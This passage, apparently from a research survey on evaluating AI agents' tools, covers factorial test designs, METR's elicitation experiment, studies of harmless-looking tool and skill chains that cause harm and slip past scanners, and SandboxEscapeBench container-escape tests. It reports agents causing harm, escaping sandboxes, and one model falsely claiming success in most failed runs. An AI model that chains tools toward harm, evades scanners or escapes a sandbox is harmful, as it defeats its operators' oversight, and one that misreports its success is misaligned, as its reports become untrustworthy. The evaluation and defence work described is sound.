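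Removing one tool at a time from the full set takes only 11 conditions for ten tools, but it understates the value of tools that can replace each other. Taking search away from the agent with all three Lean tools lowers its score by less than two points, although search adds more than 13 points for an agent with no other tools. The small drop does show that withholding search alone would hardly limit this agent.

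Adding one tool at a time to an empty set also takes 11 conditions, but it misses tools that work only together. Testing every pair as well brings the total to 56 and catches tools that work only as a pair, but it misses tasks that need three tools at once. Including every set of three brings the total to 176.

Evaluators can also treat similar tools as one group, which is reasonable because the number of tools is partly arbitrary. For example, *MM-ToolSandBox* repackaged its 511 tools as 30 larger ones with the same functions. But evaluators then can't measure how tools within a group interact.

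Evaluators can also use a fractional factorial design, which tests a carefully chosen fraction of the tool combinations. For ten tools, 128 of the 1,024 combinations are enough to estimate the average effect of every tool and every pair, provided that combinations of three or more tools have no special effects of their own. Each estimate uses the results from all 128 combinations, so it is less noisy than a comparison of two or four.

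Testing too small a fraction of the combinations mixes effects together, as the Lean results show. If Zhang and colleagues had tested only each tool alone and all three together, they would have estimated that the compiler adds 32.1 points on average, close to the 32.3 from the full experiment. But they would also have estimated that the translator lowers the score by 4.6 points, when in the full experiment it adds 0.9. In those four conditions, the agent has the translator exactly when it has both of the other tools or neither, so the estimate for the translator includes part of the interaction between the other two.

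Even testing every combination may give too little data to estimate interactions well. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components. One component was access to tools, and the others were features of the harness, such as planning instructions and memory. Liu then predicted each combination's score from the scores of the others. A formula with one term per component explained 87% of the variation, but adding a term for every pair reduced this to 75% because the larger formula fitted noise. Liu also found one possible effect of three components together, but its confidence interval almost reached zero.

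### Ceilings and the choice of scale

A score cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much tools can appear to help. On ArXivMath, a test of 49 research-level mathematics problems, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them. Tools could have added at most 8.67 points, so the small gain doesn't show that they contribute little to mathematical work in general.

Score ceilings distort interactions even more. Suppose an agent scores 50% without tools, 80% with either of two tools alone and 98% with both. If the gains added up, it would score 110% with both, which is impossible. The interaction is 98 − 80 − 80 + 50 = −12 points, which makes the tools seem to interfere with each other.

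One common remedy is to compare odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 1 without tools, 4 with either tool and 49 with both. Each tool alone multiplies the odds by 4, so two tools that worked independently in this sense would give odds of 16, or a score of about 94%. The agent does better than that. Statisticians usually take the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into addition, and then apply the same formula. The interaction is now positive:

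log 49 − log 4 − log 4 + log 1 ≈ 1.12 (natural logarithms)

The opposite can happen when scores are near zero. If an agent scores 1% without tools, 5% with either tool and 15% with both, the interaction is +6 percentage points but negative in log-odds. Dangerous-capability evaluations often produce scores this low, so evaluators should be careful about claiming that two tools reinforce each other.

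Neither scale is the correct one. Percentage points show how many more tasks the agent completes, while log-odds account for the last few points being harder to gain. Some results have the same sign on both scales. For example, the interaction is negative on both in the Lean experiment without the translator, where search doubles the odds of success when there is no compiler but multiplies them by only 1.03 when there is one. The safest practice is to publish all four scores. For a decision about releasing an agent, the score with both tools usually matters more than the interaction.

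### When more tools lower the score

In the closure calculation, an extra tool can never reduce what an agent can reach. Adding tools can still lower measured scores, because a real agent has to notice and choose the right one. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) let an agent choose from all 158 tools instead of a filtered selection. On tasks where tools should help, the agent's accuracy fell from 24.9% to 18.0%, and it used tools less often.

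Web search can make a model less accurate than it would be from memory. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked four models to estimate statistics with and without web search. Search raised Claude Sonnet's median error by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%. Only GPT-5.2 seemed to benefit, and its improvement was not statistically significant.

Agents may also give up too early. In *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026), a standard agent failed 18 tasks despite having every tool it needed. In 15 of them, it stopped because it concluded that no available tool could complete the chain. An agent that explored several branches separately did better, completing 88% of the tasks even though its list also contained about 40 extra tools that made the choice harder.

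A low score with many tools may reflect the agent's confusion more than the limits of the tools. An agent with ten tools could in principle ignore seven of them, so its best score with any subset of the ten is also evidence of what it can do with all of them. An evaluator who uses the best score this way should rerun the test with that subset, since the highest of many noisy scores is probably partly luck.

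### METR's experiment of 2024

METR's experiment was an early attempt to measure how much a model gains from improvements made after its initial training. It was partly about safety margins, because if someone could steal a model and cheaply make it much more capable, a developer's tests would have to allow for that.

METR used 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming, repairing servers, simple hacking, answering questions and getting around a program that tries to shut another one down. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended as at least ten times what an efficient solution needs. There were four versions of the harness:

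- Basic: the agent could run commands and Python code.
- Chat: the agent called its tools through OpenAI's own message format.
- All tools: METR added tools for browsing, vision, file editing and structured reasoning. It also adjusted the prompts and made the agent more robust.
- All tools with a reward model: at each step the agent proposed eight actions and took the one that a second model rated highest. METR trained this second model on 8,947 human ratings.

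With the basic harness, the original GPT-4 completed about 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and the June 2023 version completed 30%. METR's own changes to the harness and tools raised this to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gain from OpenAI's additional training was far larger, and was about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

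METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a competently trained model much more capable by such means. It cautioned that it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained model, so that model's 5% may be too low. It also cautioned that the tasks were not mainly about dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI might have left more room for easy improvement.

METR added browsing, vision and the rest together, along with changes to the prompts, so the result can't be used to separate their effects. Even the simplest agent had a command line, which may already have let it do some of what the new tools allowed. The models are also several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

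### Comparisons with and without tools in 2025 and 2026

Newer models sometimes gain much more. Anthropic reports these scores for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026):

| Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chartography: reading specialised charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD: writing code that reproduces a 3D part from images | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf: answering professional questions about documents | 85.4% | 85.1% |

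The BenchCAD score measures how far the rebuilt shape overlaps with the original, and 1 is a perfect match. On these tests the tools doubled two scores and left the third almost unchanged. The score without tools poorly predicts the score with them. On BenchCAD, Claude Opus 5 and the older Claude Fable 5 scored nearly the same without tools (0.366 and 0.376), but with tools Opus 5 scored 0.821 and Fable 5 scored 0.675.

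Some comparisons change more than the tools. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page summarising an earlier Anthropic evaluation, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% with reasoning alone and 64.7% with search, page fetching and code. The second setup also condensed the agent's history every 50,000 tokens, up to 3 million in total, so part of the gain may come from the harness rather than the tools.

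Most of these comparisons turn all the tools on or off together. The three tests in the table did this with a container for running code and a tool for cropping images, so the results cannot show whether the agent needed both.

Other studies add tools in steps. *PRBench* (2025) tested five models on 300 finance and 250 legal tasks without web search, with it, and with both search and code. Search lowered five of the ten scores, and adding code rarely helped. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the results of training runs, compares a single answer, an agent with code, and an agent with code and search. This design shows what each tool adds to the ones before it. But *PRBench* did not test code alone, and *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* did not test search alone, so neither can measure the interaction between search and code.

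A few recent experiments vary tools jointly. Besides the study of Lean, *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) estimates the separate effects of three tools, of each pair and of the full trio on writing programs for graphics processors. In one early round with the model Qwen3-Coder-30B, each tool on average reduced the share of programs that compiled by 0.020, while every pair had a positive interaction of 0.081. By the fifth round all of these effects had vanished, so an evaluator who tested at only one stage could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

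None of these joint experiments concerns a dangerous capability. Measuring the joint effect of two tools would take little extra work for developers who already test with both tools and with neither, since they would only need to add a test of each tool alone. In Anthropic's chart test, for example, they would add code without cropping and cropping without code, although an agent that can run code can probably write its own cropping tool.

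## Testing chains of ordinary tools

Security researchers test tools together for harmful outcomes, such as leaked passwords, that appear only when an agent uses several harmless-looking tools in sequence. The three-node proof showed that such combinations can exist, and since 2025 several teams have searched for them in real and simulated agents.

The first difficulty is choosing which sequences of tools to test. An agent with 50 tools has 2,450 possible sequences of two different tools and 117,600 of three, and most would serve no purpose. The researchers therefore pick a harm in advance and look for sequences that lead to it.

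### Searching backwards from a dangerous operation

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) start from the end of the chain in *ChainFuzzer*. Their program is named after fuzzing, which means testing software by feeding it many varied inputs until something goes wrong.

The program first searches the code of every tool for high-impact operations from a fixed catalogue: running a system command, running program code, sending a network request, querying a database, and filling in a text template that may contain code. A tool counts only if its inputs can change what the operation does, which excludes a tool that always runs the same command. Wu and colleagues applied this to 20 popular open-source agent applications with a total of 998 tools, of which 199 qualified.

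The program then works backwards to find tools that could supply those inputs. It links two tools directly if one returns something the other accepts, such as a web address, and indirectly if one saves something, for example in a file, that the other can later read. These rules allow many sequences that nobody would use, so a language model discards the ones that make no sense as a task. This left 2,388 candidate chains. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of them by hand and found that every link was real in 183.

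The closure calculation needs somebody to write down the rules of combination. This first stage partly solves that problem by using a program to derive the rules from the tools' code, but somebody still has to write the catalogue of dangerous operations. The chains are also simple sequences, so the method may miss a harm that needs the outputs of two separate tools at once.

In the second stage, the program looks for a request that makes the agent follow the chain. It writes a first version, runs the agent and records every tool call. If the agent leaves the chain, a language model identifies the cause, such as a later step needing a file that no earlier step created, and changes the relevant part of the request. The program accepts a request once the agent has followed the chain in five runs in a row, and it found such a request for 2,213 of the chains. In the sample of 200 chains, the agent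 completed the chain in 27% of runs with the first version of the request and in 95% with the repaired one. These repairs are a form of elicitation, and without them the program confirmed 96 vulnerabilities instead of 365.

Finally, the program inserts a harmful test input where an attacker could put it, either in the user's message or in outside content such as a web page. If the model refuses, the program changes the form of the input and tries again. It uses a separate check for each type of operation to determine whether the attack worked. An attack on a database query must affect the results, while for a system command it is enough that the test input reached the operation. The program keeps the request, the test input, the record of tool calls and the evidence of the effect so a developer can reproduce the problem.

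Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the agents' model and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 needed more than one tool and 63 needed only one. The search took 68 hours and about 121 million tokens.

The attacker was the user in 225 cases, and the attack came through outside content in the other 140. Whether an attack by the user reveals a vulnerability depends on whose computer the agent runs on. Wu and colleagues consider a malicious user of a company-hosted agent, who could damage the company's systems. But one of the 20 applications is OpenClaw, which people often run on their own machines, where they could type the same command themselves.

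### Why 302 of 365 is not the share of chains

Of the vulnerabilities Wu and colleagues found in agents, 83% involve several tools, and they conclude that testing single tools would miss the majority. The share among all vulnerabilities could differ from 83%, because their search was aimed at chains and nobody knows what fraction of each kind it finds. Suppose it finds 90% of the vulnerabilities that need several tools and 30% of those that need one. The applications would then contain about 336 of the first kind and 210 of the second, and chains would make up 62% of the total. If the two detection rates were swapped, the share would be 93%.

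The catalogue also limits the search to five types of operation. If a tool shows one customer's records to another because it never checks who is asking, it would not appear in the results unless it also had a flaw from the catalogue. Many single-tool vulnerabilities and some chains are of this sort.

The total also depends on how vulnerabilities are counted. There are 365 vulnerabilities but only 199 tools with a high-impact operation, so some of those tools must account for more than one. If harmful input can reach one badly written tool by ten routes, counting the routes gives ten vulnerabilities, while counting the places in the code that need repair gives one.

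Wu and colleagues also ran the program without the stage that extracts chains, and it found 63 vulnerabilities. This result is weak evidence about ordinary single-tool testing, because a program that cannot look for chains will not report any. Running an existing single-tool tester on the same 20 applications would be a better comparison.

None of this casts doubt on the individual findings. Widely used applications contain hundreds of routes by which harmful input can pass through several tools and reach a dangerous operation, and a developer can replay each one.

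### Chains that an attacker arranged

In ChainFuzzer, the tester chooses the chain and writes a request that leads the agent through it. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) also invents part of the agent's history. Its tests take place mainly in simulated environments, such as a bank, a travel service and an office. A language model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last should look harmful. In one case, the earlier steps look like routine tidying, but the chain ends with the loss of the only copy of a document. A second model runs every call in the environment and repairs the ones that fail.

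The agent under test receives a fabricated conversation in which it has already carried out the earlier steps. A third model then has up to three turns to persuade it to take the last step. Li and colleagues defend this setup as realistic because an attacker who has taken over an account might be able to forge such a history.

Across 483 cases and eight models, the attack succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. Much of this success does not depend on the chain. Li and colleagues also tried a single request for the final goal, without the invented history, on 390 of the cases. It succeeded in 72.8% of them, compared with 95.1% for the full method. This difference probably overstates the effect of the history, because the full method allowed up to three attempts at the last step and the single request allowed one.

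The rate was also much lower with real tools. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a live file system and a live browser, and the attacker could no longer see the data in advance. On 32 tasks, prepared chains succeeded in 35.5% of attempts and improvised attacks in 12.5%. This suggests that preparing a chain helps, though the sample is small.

GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged whether each one had succeeded. The tool calls actually ran, which limits how wrong the judge could be, but no human checked a sample of its verdicts. The models tested are also several generations old.

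*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method and compared it with four other kinds of drawn-out attack. Tool chaining had the highest success rate against each of the six models, from 73.3% to 96.3%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the most resistant model overall, but tool chaining still succeeded against it in 73.3% of cases, compared with 27.2% for persuasion over several turns. Jiang and colleagues attribute chaining's success to the way it splits a harmful task into harmless-looking calls. That is plausible, but the chaining attack was also allowed up to 20 turns, while persuasion was limited to 7.

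### Chains that the agent put together

For someone running an ordinary agent, it matters more whether the agent will combine harmless parts into something harmful through its own planning. Three studies from 2026 examine this using skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. People download skills from public marketplaces, and an agent may have a dozen or more installed.

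Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, ran the clearest experiment. Each of their 150 cases has one skill that can only look for things and another that can change things. They tested nine models on every case, five times in each of five conditions:

| Condition | Average rate of harm |
|---|---|
| neither skill | 0% |
| the searching skill only | 0% |
| the acting skill only | 1.4% |
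| both skills, neutral task | 33.6% |
| both skills, instructions to link them | 35.9% |

The first four conditions give an interaction of 32.2 percentage points (33.6 − 0 − 1.4 + 0). It is this large partly because Xie and colleagues count a trial as harmful only if the agent changes the same target that the searching skill found, which an agent with only one skill can hardly ever do.

In the last two rows, telling the agents to link the skills raised the rate by only about two points, so the agents that linked them mostly did so without being told. But the researchers built each pair of skills to fit together and wrote a task to suit it, so 33.6% is not the rate for skills that a user happens to install.

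The average also hides large differences between models. With the neutral task, DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in 91.5% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 48.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Even with explicit instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 caused harm in only 0.7% of trials and GPT-5.4 in 4.0%. These models could probably pass a result from one skill to another, since weaker ones did. Their low rates are therefore probably evidence of propensity, and someone who bypassed their safeguards might get a very different result from the same skills.

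Two further experiments in the study test the agent's judgement more than its abilities. In one, five models decided whether to install a harmful skill. Their average installation rate rose from 1.1% to 83.9% when another skill had first given an approving review. In the other, ten models decided whether to approve risky requests. They approved 15.7% with unrelated background information, 27.0% with related information and 34.0% after a skill had given strong advice. Related information, without any second skill, therefore accounted for more than half of the total increase.

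In *CompoSkill*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested skills from the marketplace ClawHub that had all passed its safety audits. They wrote 380 tasks for 76 professional roles and gave each agent skills that suited its role. To find dangerous chains, they built a graph that links two skills when one produces a kind of output, such as a file or a message, that the other can use. They then searched the graph for short paths from a skill that reads sensitive information to one that sends it out, runs a command or has some other lasting effect.

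In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker knows the user's job but not which skills are installed, and hides a set of ordinary business steps in content that the agent will read. The steps name no skills, so the agent has to choose them and connect them into a chain. The researchers measured separately how often the agent formed the whole chain and how often it then did the harm. Across four models and two agent programs, agents formed the chain in 13.4% to 64.1% of tasks and did the harm in 12.1% to 45.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash in the program Nanobot formed the chain in 54.3% of tasks but did the harm in only 25.4%, so a test that recorded only the final harm would have missed more than half of the chains it formed. A language model judged each run, and the researchers then checked its verdicts by hand.

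With DeepSeek-V4 in Nanobot, the average rate of harm rose from 35.2% for chains of two skills to 55.4% for three, then fell to 37.8%, 33.6% and 21.8% for four, five and six. Liu and colleagues suggest that one intermediate skill makes the handover look like routine work, while further steps only add places where the agent can fail. The closure calculation does not reflect this effect of chain length, because it treats a result six steps away as no harder to reach than a result one step away.

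In the simplest version of the experiment in *Runaway Reaction*, by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), the attacker does less. They collected 4,000 public skills and chose eight harmful outcomes, such as sending out passwords or destroying files. For each outcome, they split the necessary abilities in half and found 70 pairs of skills that supplied one half each, or 560 pairs in all. They then gave the agent a harmless task, such as tidying up a script, and checked in a sandbox whether the harmful outcome had occurred.

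The harmful outcome occurred for 17.0% of the chosen skill pairs, compared with 3.1% of random pairs and 7.1% of pairs picked because their descriptions resembled the harmful goal. The figure for random pairs is probably closer to what an ordinary user would face, although each trial looked for only one outcome. The study gives no rates for an agent with only one of the two skills or with neither, so readers cannot tell how much of the harm came from the combination and how much the agent would have done with its basic tools.

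When the task contained information that helped the agent connect the two skills, the chosen pairs caused harm in 27.9% of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o mini. Zhou and colleagues also let a program rewrite both skills using feedback from earlier runs, as long as each skill still passed a safety check on its own. The rates then rose to 73.8% and 32.1%. The rewritten skills are no longer the published versions, so these are chains that an attacker arranged.

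Rewriting achieved little when a necessary ability was missing. With a harmless task, it raised the rate for random pairs only from 3.1% to 4.5%, but for the chosen pairs from 17.0% to 52.3%. This is good evidence that the skills' abilities matter, not only their wording. The exact figures are less certain, because the paper elsewhere describes success with harmless tasks as low even after rewriting, which is hard to reconcile with 52.3%.

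### Comparing the rates

| Study | Parts combined | Who made the chain | Test of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | tools in 20 applications | tester | test input reaches or affects a dangerous operation | 302 vulnerabilities that need several tools |
| Li and colleagues | tool calls in simulated environments | attacker, with an invented history | verdict of GPT-4.1 | 91.2% on average |
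| Xie and colleagues | pairs of skills built for the test | agent, on a neutral task | change to the discovered target in a sandbox | 33.6% on average |
| Liu and colleagues | audited marketplace skills | attacker gives the steps, agent picks the skills | verdict of a language model, checked by hand | 12.1% to 45.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | pairs of unmodified marketplace skills | attacker picks the pair, agent links it on a harmless task | consequence in a sandbox | 17.0% |

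The rates broadly fall as the attacker does less of the work. However, the studies also differ in their models, harms and tests of success, so the table cannot show how much of the fall is due to the attacker doing less. In Xie and colleagues' results alone, rates on the same cases range from 0% to 91.5%, depending on the model.

A chain that an attacker arranged is evidence of what the agent can do with these tools. Measuring what it tends to do in ordinary use requires ordinary tasks and toolsets. Of these results, only the 3.1% for random pairs comes close to such a measurement.

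### What checks on single components missed

Marketplaces usually check a skill with a scanner, a program that inspects its instructions and code for signs of danger. Zhou and colleagues ran three scanners on the skills in their chosen pairs, and each passed about 98% of them. After the rewriting made the pairs far more dangerous, the scanners still passed between 92% and 97% of the skills.

Liu and colleagues also tested scanners by removing every skill that a scanner flagged and then repeating the attack. Agents formed the harmful chain in 63.2% of tasks without a scanner, and the three scanners reduced this to 40.8%, 36.8% and 31.6%. Liu and colleagues stress that at least half of the chains survived, but a reduction of a third to a half is also substantial. A scanner can break a chain without detecting it, because removing one necessary skill is enough. The strictest scanner also lowered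 the agents' score on ordinary tasks from 0.69 to 0.60.

Checks on single requests have the same weakness. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the judge rated fewer than 2% of the attacker's requests as harmful when it rated each one separately. Jiang and colleagues used a classifier to screen prompts before they reached the agent, but tool chaining still succeeded in 46.7% to 66.5% of cases, depending on the model.

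Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to weigh the possible harms and benefits of each tool call in light of the conversation so far. This instruction lowered the attacker's success rate on the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6%, but it helped much less once the attacker had adapted. By the third attempt, the attacker succeeded in 86.7% of cases with the instruction and 93.4% without it.

The three-node proof implies that a scanner that checks one skill at a time cannot rule out dangerous combinations. Checking every pair is not enough either. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tools, each of which may run in only two of three networks. Any two of the tools share a network, but no network allows all three. The paper's own method checks the whole set, but this considerably reduces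 usefulness. In a catalogue of 16 security policies, its default mode blocked 79.2% of pairs and a looser mode blocked 42.5%.

Even a check of all the tools together would have missed the key that Steinberger's assistant found, because the key was not part of any tool.

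## Testing whether an agent finds means it was not given

To test whether an agent finds means it was not given, such as the key that Steinberger's assistant found, evaluators put the agent in an environment that contains something useful, don't tell it what that is, and record what happens. In one of these tests, agents also found ways to get in that the evaluators had not known about.

### From taking stock to reuse

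Discovering an affordance usually takes four steps. The agent first examines its environment, for example by listing files and installed programs. It then guesses what an item lets it do; for instance, it might guess that a long string of characters in a settings file is the key to a paid service. Next, it tests the guess by trying the item. If the guess was right, the agent can use the item again later in the same task or in another.

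The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, put the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox with almost no network access and asked it to learn as much as it could about how and why it was there. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI reports that the agent identified the institute by name, inferred an employee's full name, and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research from a list of more than a thousand model names. AISI tried to hide more after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

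AISI had asked for this exploration, and agents may not explore much by themselves. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent free to choose its own tasks did not list or read the files around it unless its instructions encouraged it to. An evaluator should therefore tell the agent to look when testing what it can find, but leave that instruction out when testing how likely it is to find something in ordinary use.

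*Look Before You Leap* (2026) makes exploration a separate phase. The agent gets a fixed number of actions and no task, then writes a summary of what it learned, such as which items are available and what hidden constraints the tools have. The more detailed routine in *SkillMentor* (2026) tells the agent to try representative web services, work out which produce data and which accept it, feed the output of one into the next, and test combinations that seem meaningful.

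Written notes matter for reuse because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and loses whatever falls outside it. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current agents explore by random sampling rather than curiosity. A curious agent, as the paper describes it, would keep a model of how its environment responds, improve that model from what it observes, choose actions that it expects to improve the model further, and retain the improvements beyond the context window. Random sampling may well make current agents inefficient, but they can still find a password that way.

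*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example of the whole sequence, from OpenAI's 2024 test of its model o1. The test was a "capture the flag" exercise, where the goal is to obtain a hidden piece of text called the flag. The model scanned the network and found that a configuration mistake had left a control interface exposed on the computer hosting the test. It then used the interface to read protected files.

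### The chance of finding and the chance of using

For an agent to reach something through a means that nobody gave it, it has to find the means and then use it. The probability is

P(reach) = P(find) × P(use | find)

where the last term is the chance that the agent uses the means, given that it has found it. If an agent finds a key in 80% of runs and uses it in half of those, it reaches the service in 40%. The split is useful because the two kinds of failure call for different responses. Somebody can fix a failure to find with one sentence in the prompt, while an agent that finds a weakness and lacks the skill to use it won't gain much from being told where it is.

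Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) measured the two parts most clearly, in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. They took three existing tests and planted the complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. In two of the tests, the solution was a file with an obvious name in the agent's working directory. In the third, it was a command described in its help text as returning the full solution. They counted the runs in which the solution appeared in the agent's input, and the runs in which the agent did anything with it, such as opening the file. The table gives the range across three models.

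| Test | Agent saw the solution | Agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | 78.6% to 81.2% | 37.1% to 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: software repairs | 53.4% to 98.2% | 5.9% to 17.4% |
| AppWorld: everyday tasks in simulated apps | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b saw the solution in about 81% of runs and used it in 46% of those, which gives the 37% in the table. On AppWorld, the same model saw the help text in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%.

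These agents mostly failed at the second part. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the reasoning that followed when an agent saw the solution but didn't use it. The model found no case of an agent avoiding the solution as a possible trap, and usually the reasoning didn't mention the solution at all. When the researchers put the solution directly into the prompt, agents solved substantially more tasks, so they could use the information but had overlooked it.

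On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used a solution it had seen in 18% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting, 37% at the middle one and 46% at the highest. When Engländer and colleagues gave agents a file editor in addition to the command line, the agents completed more tasks but became less likely, in every configuration, to use a solution they had seen. The researchers conjecture that agents with a dedicated editor start editing instead of looking around. If so, an evaluator who compares toolsets by score alone could miss that the agent with fewer tools makes better use of its surroundings.

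The exact rates depend on broad definitions, which count a file name in a long listing as seeing the solution and opening the file as using it. The results also may not generalize, because none of the three models was among the strongest of 2026 and an agent might treat an answer key differently from a password. Even if the rate per run is low, an agent that is run many times can be likely to use the solution at least once. One of the models used the planted solution on Terminal-Bench in 50% of single attempts, but on 93% of tasks it did so at least once in ten attempts.

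### A sandbox inside a sandbox

The planted solutions were easy to use once an agent had noticed them. Marchand and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford built a test, SandboxEscapeBench, in which the means are also hard to use. It measures whether an agent can break out of a container, a common kind of sandbox that separates programs from the rest of a computer but shares its kernel, the core of the operating system.

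To let agents escape safely, the researchers ran each container inside a virtual machine, which is a complete simulated computer, and put the flag in a file on the virtual machine outside the container. An agent that reads the flag has left the container but is still inside the virtual machine. Success requires the exact text of the flag. This requirement mattered because the model DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of the failed runs that the researchers examined, and it submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run.

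The agent has a command line, administrator rights inside most of the containers, and an internet connection without a search tool. The prompt instructs the agent to escape the container it is in by looking for weaknesses in the configuration, the software that runs the container or the kernel, but doesn't specify which weakness is present. This is much more guidance than an agent would have in ordinary work, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent would try to escape unprompted.

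Each of the 18 tasks contains a publicly known type of weakness and has a reference solution confirming that an escape is possible. Four involve software for managing groups of containers, eight involve the software and settings for running a single container, and six involve the kernel. A security expert sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty.

| Level | Tasks | Expert's estimated time | Success of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
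|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | under 10 minutes | high |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | high |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% each |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | none |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | none |

Two other experts later rated the tasks independently. One gave the same rating as the first expert on only 11 tasks and the other on 10, but neither differed from the first expert by more than two levels on any task.

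Nine models made five attempts at each task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The overall success rates of five of them were:

| Model | Successful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39% to 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19% to 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11% to 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16% | 9% to 24% |

At level 3, the interval for both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 was 26% to 56%. No model succeeded at level 4 or 5.

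Opus 4.5 escaped in 49% of 90 runs overall, but its success rate varied widely by level. It succeeded in 14 of 35 runs at level 3 and in none of 25 at levels 4 and 5, so it must have succeeded in practically all 30 runs at levels 1 and 2, where the containers were badly configured. The overall rate therefore mainly reflects how many tasks of each kind the researchers included. The intervals are probably also too narrow, at least as a guide to new tasks, because they treat five attempts at one task as attempts at five different tasks.

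These easy cases matter in practice because, as Marchand and colleagues note, such misconfigurations arise in developers' tools, quickly built prototypes and improvised test setups. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful breakout used an already disclosed weakness, so careful configuration and timely updates would have stopped the breakouts.

### Budgets and agents that stop early

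Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The researchers calculated this from existing runs by counting how many had succeeded within each budget. Most successful runs took fewer than 25 messages, but more than a tenth of the solutions by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 took over 100. Marchand and colleagues warn that the trend describes the tasks as a group, and that the absence of a success at, say, 100,000 tokens does not rule out a given weakness.

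Extra tokens probably help in different ways on different tasks. On one level 3 task, the successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that an escape takes a minimum amount of work and that shorter attempts will fail. On a level 2 task, the number varied widely among successful runs, so several short attempts may work better than one long attempt with the same total number of tokens.

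A larger token budget does not help an agent that stops before using up the one it has. Marchand and colleagues took one record for each combination of model and task and had a language model judge how the agent behaved. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped calling tools before its tokens ran out. The figure was 80% for gpt-oss-120b and 67% for GPT-5-mini. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 never stopped early. Each percentage comes from at most 18 records, but the differences are too large to be noise.

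GPT-5.2 succeeded about half as often as the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also used language resembling a refusal in about 46% of its runs, mostly to ask for proof of authorisation, and the researchers attribute many of the failures of models that do this to that behaviour. Its score of 27% may therefore be well below its ability. Haiku 4.5 scored only 18%, but it kept trying until its tokens ran out, so its score is better evidence of a lack of skill.

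### What hints reveal

Marchand and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which the prompt names the weakness. If the agent no longer has to find anything, its success rate with this hint estimates P(use | find), the probability that it succeeds once it has found the weakness. Dividing the success rate without the hint by the rate with it then estimates P(find). For example, an agent that escapes in 20% of runs without the hint and 40% with it probably finds the weakness about half the time.

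When the budget was below 100,000 tokens, hints greatly sped up both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so searching for the weakness apparently takes up much of the early effort. With larger budgets, hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks and let it reach solutions with far fewer tokens, but they barely changed GPT-5's results. By a simple calculation, Opus 4.5 still missed the weakness in about half of the cases where it could have exploited it, while GPT-5 found nearly every weakness it could exploit.

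This reading of GPT-5 could be wrong, though. Marchand and colleagues suggest that when GPT-5 explores without a hint, it learns about the environment in ways that help it later, and that a hint may narrow its search too early. The hint would then help GPT-5 find the weakness but make it worse at using it, and the two effects could cancel out. A hint can also make a weakness easier to use, because the name of a known flaw may remind a model of published methods for exploiting it. To separate these explanations, evaluators could let the agent explore first and give the hint halfway through, or check the records of unhinted runs to see when the agent identifies the weakness.

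Even so, the comparison is useful and takes little effort. If Opus 4.5 fails a hard task without a hint, a developer might conclude that the task is beyond it, even though an attacker who already knows the weakness could supply the hint in one sentence.

### Four routes that the designers had not foreseen

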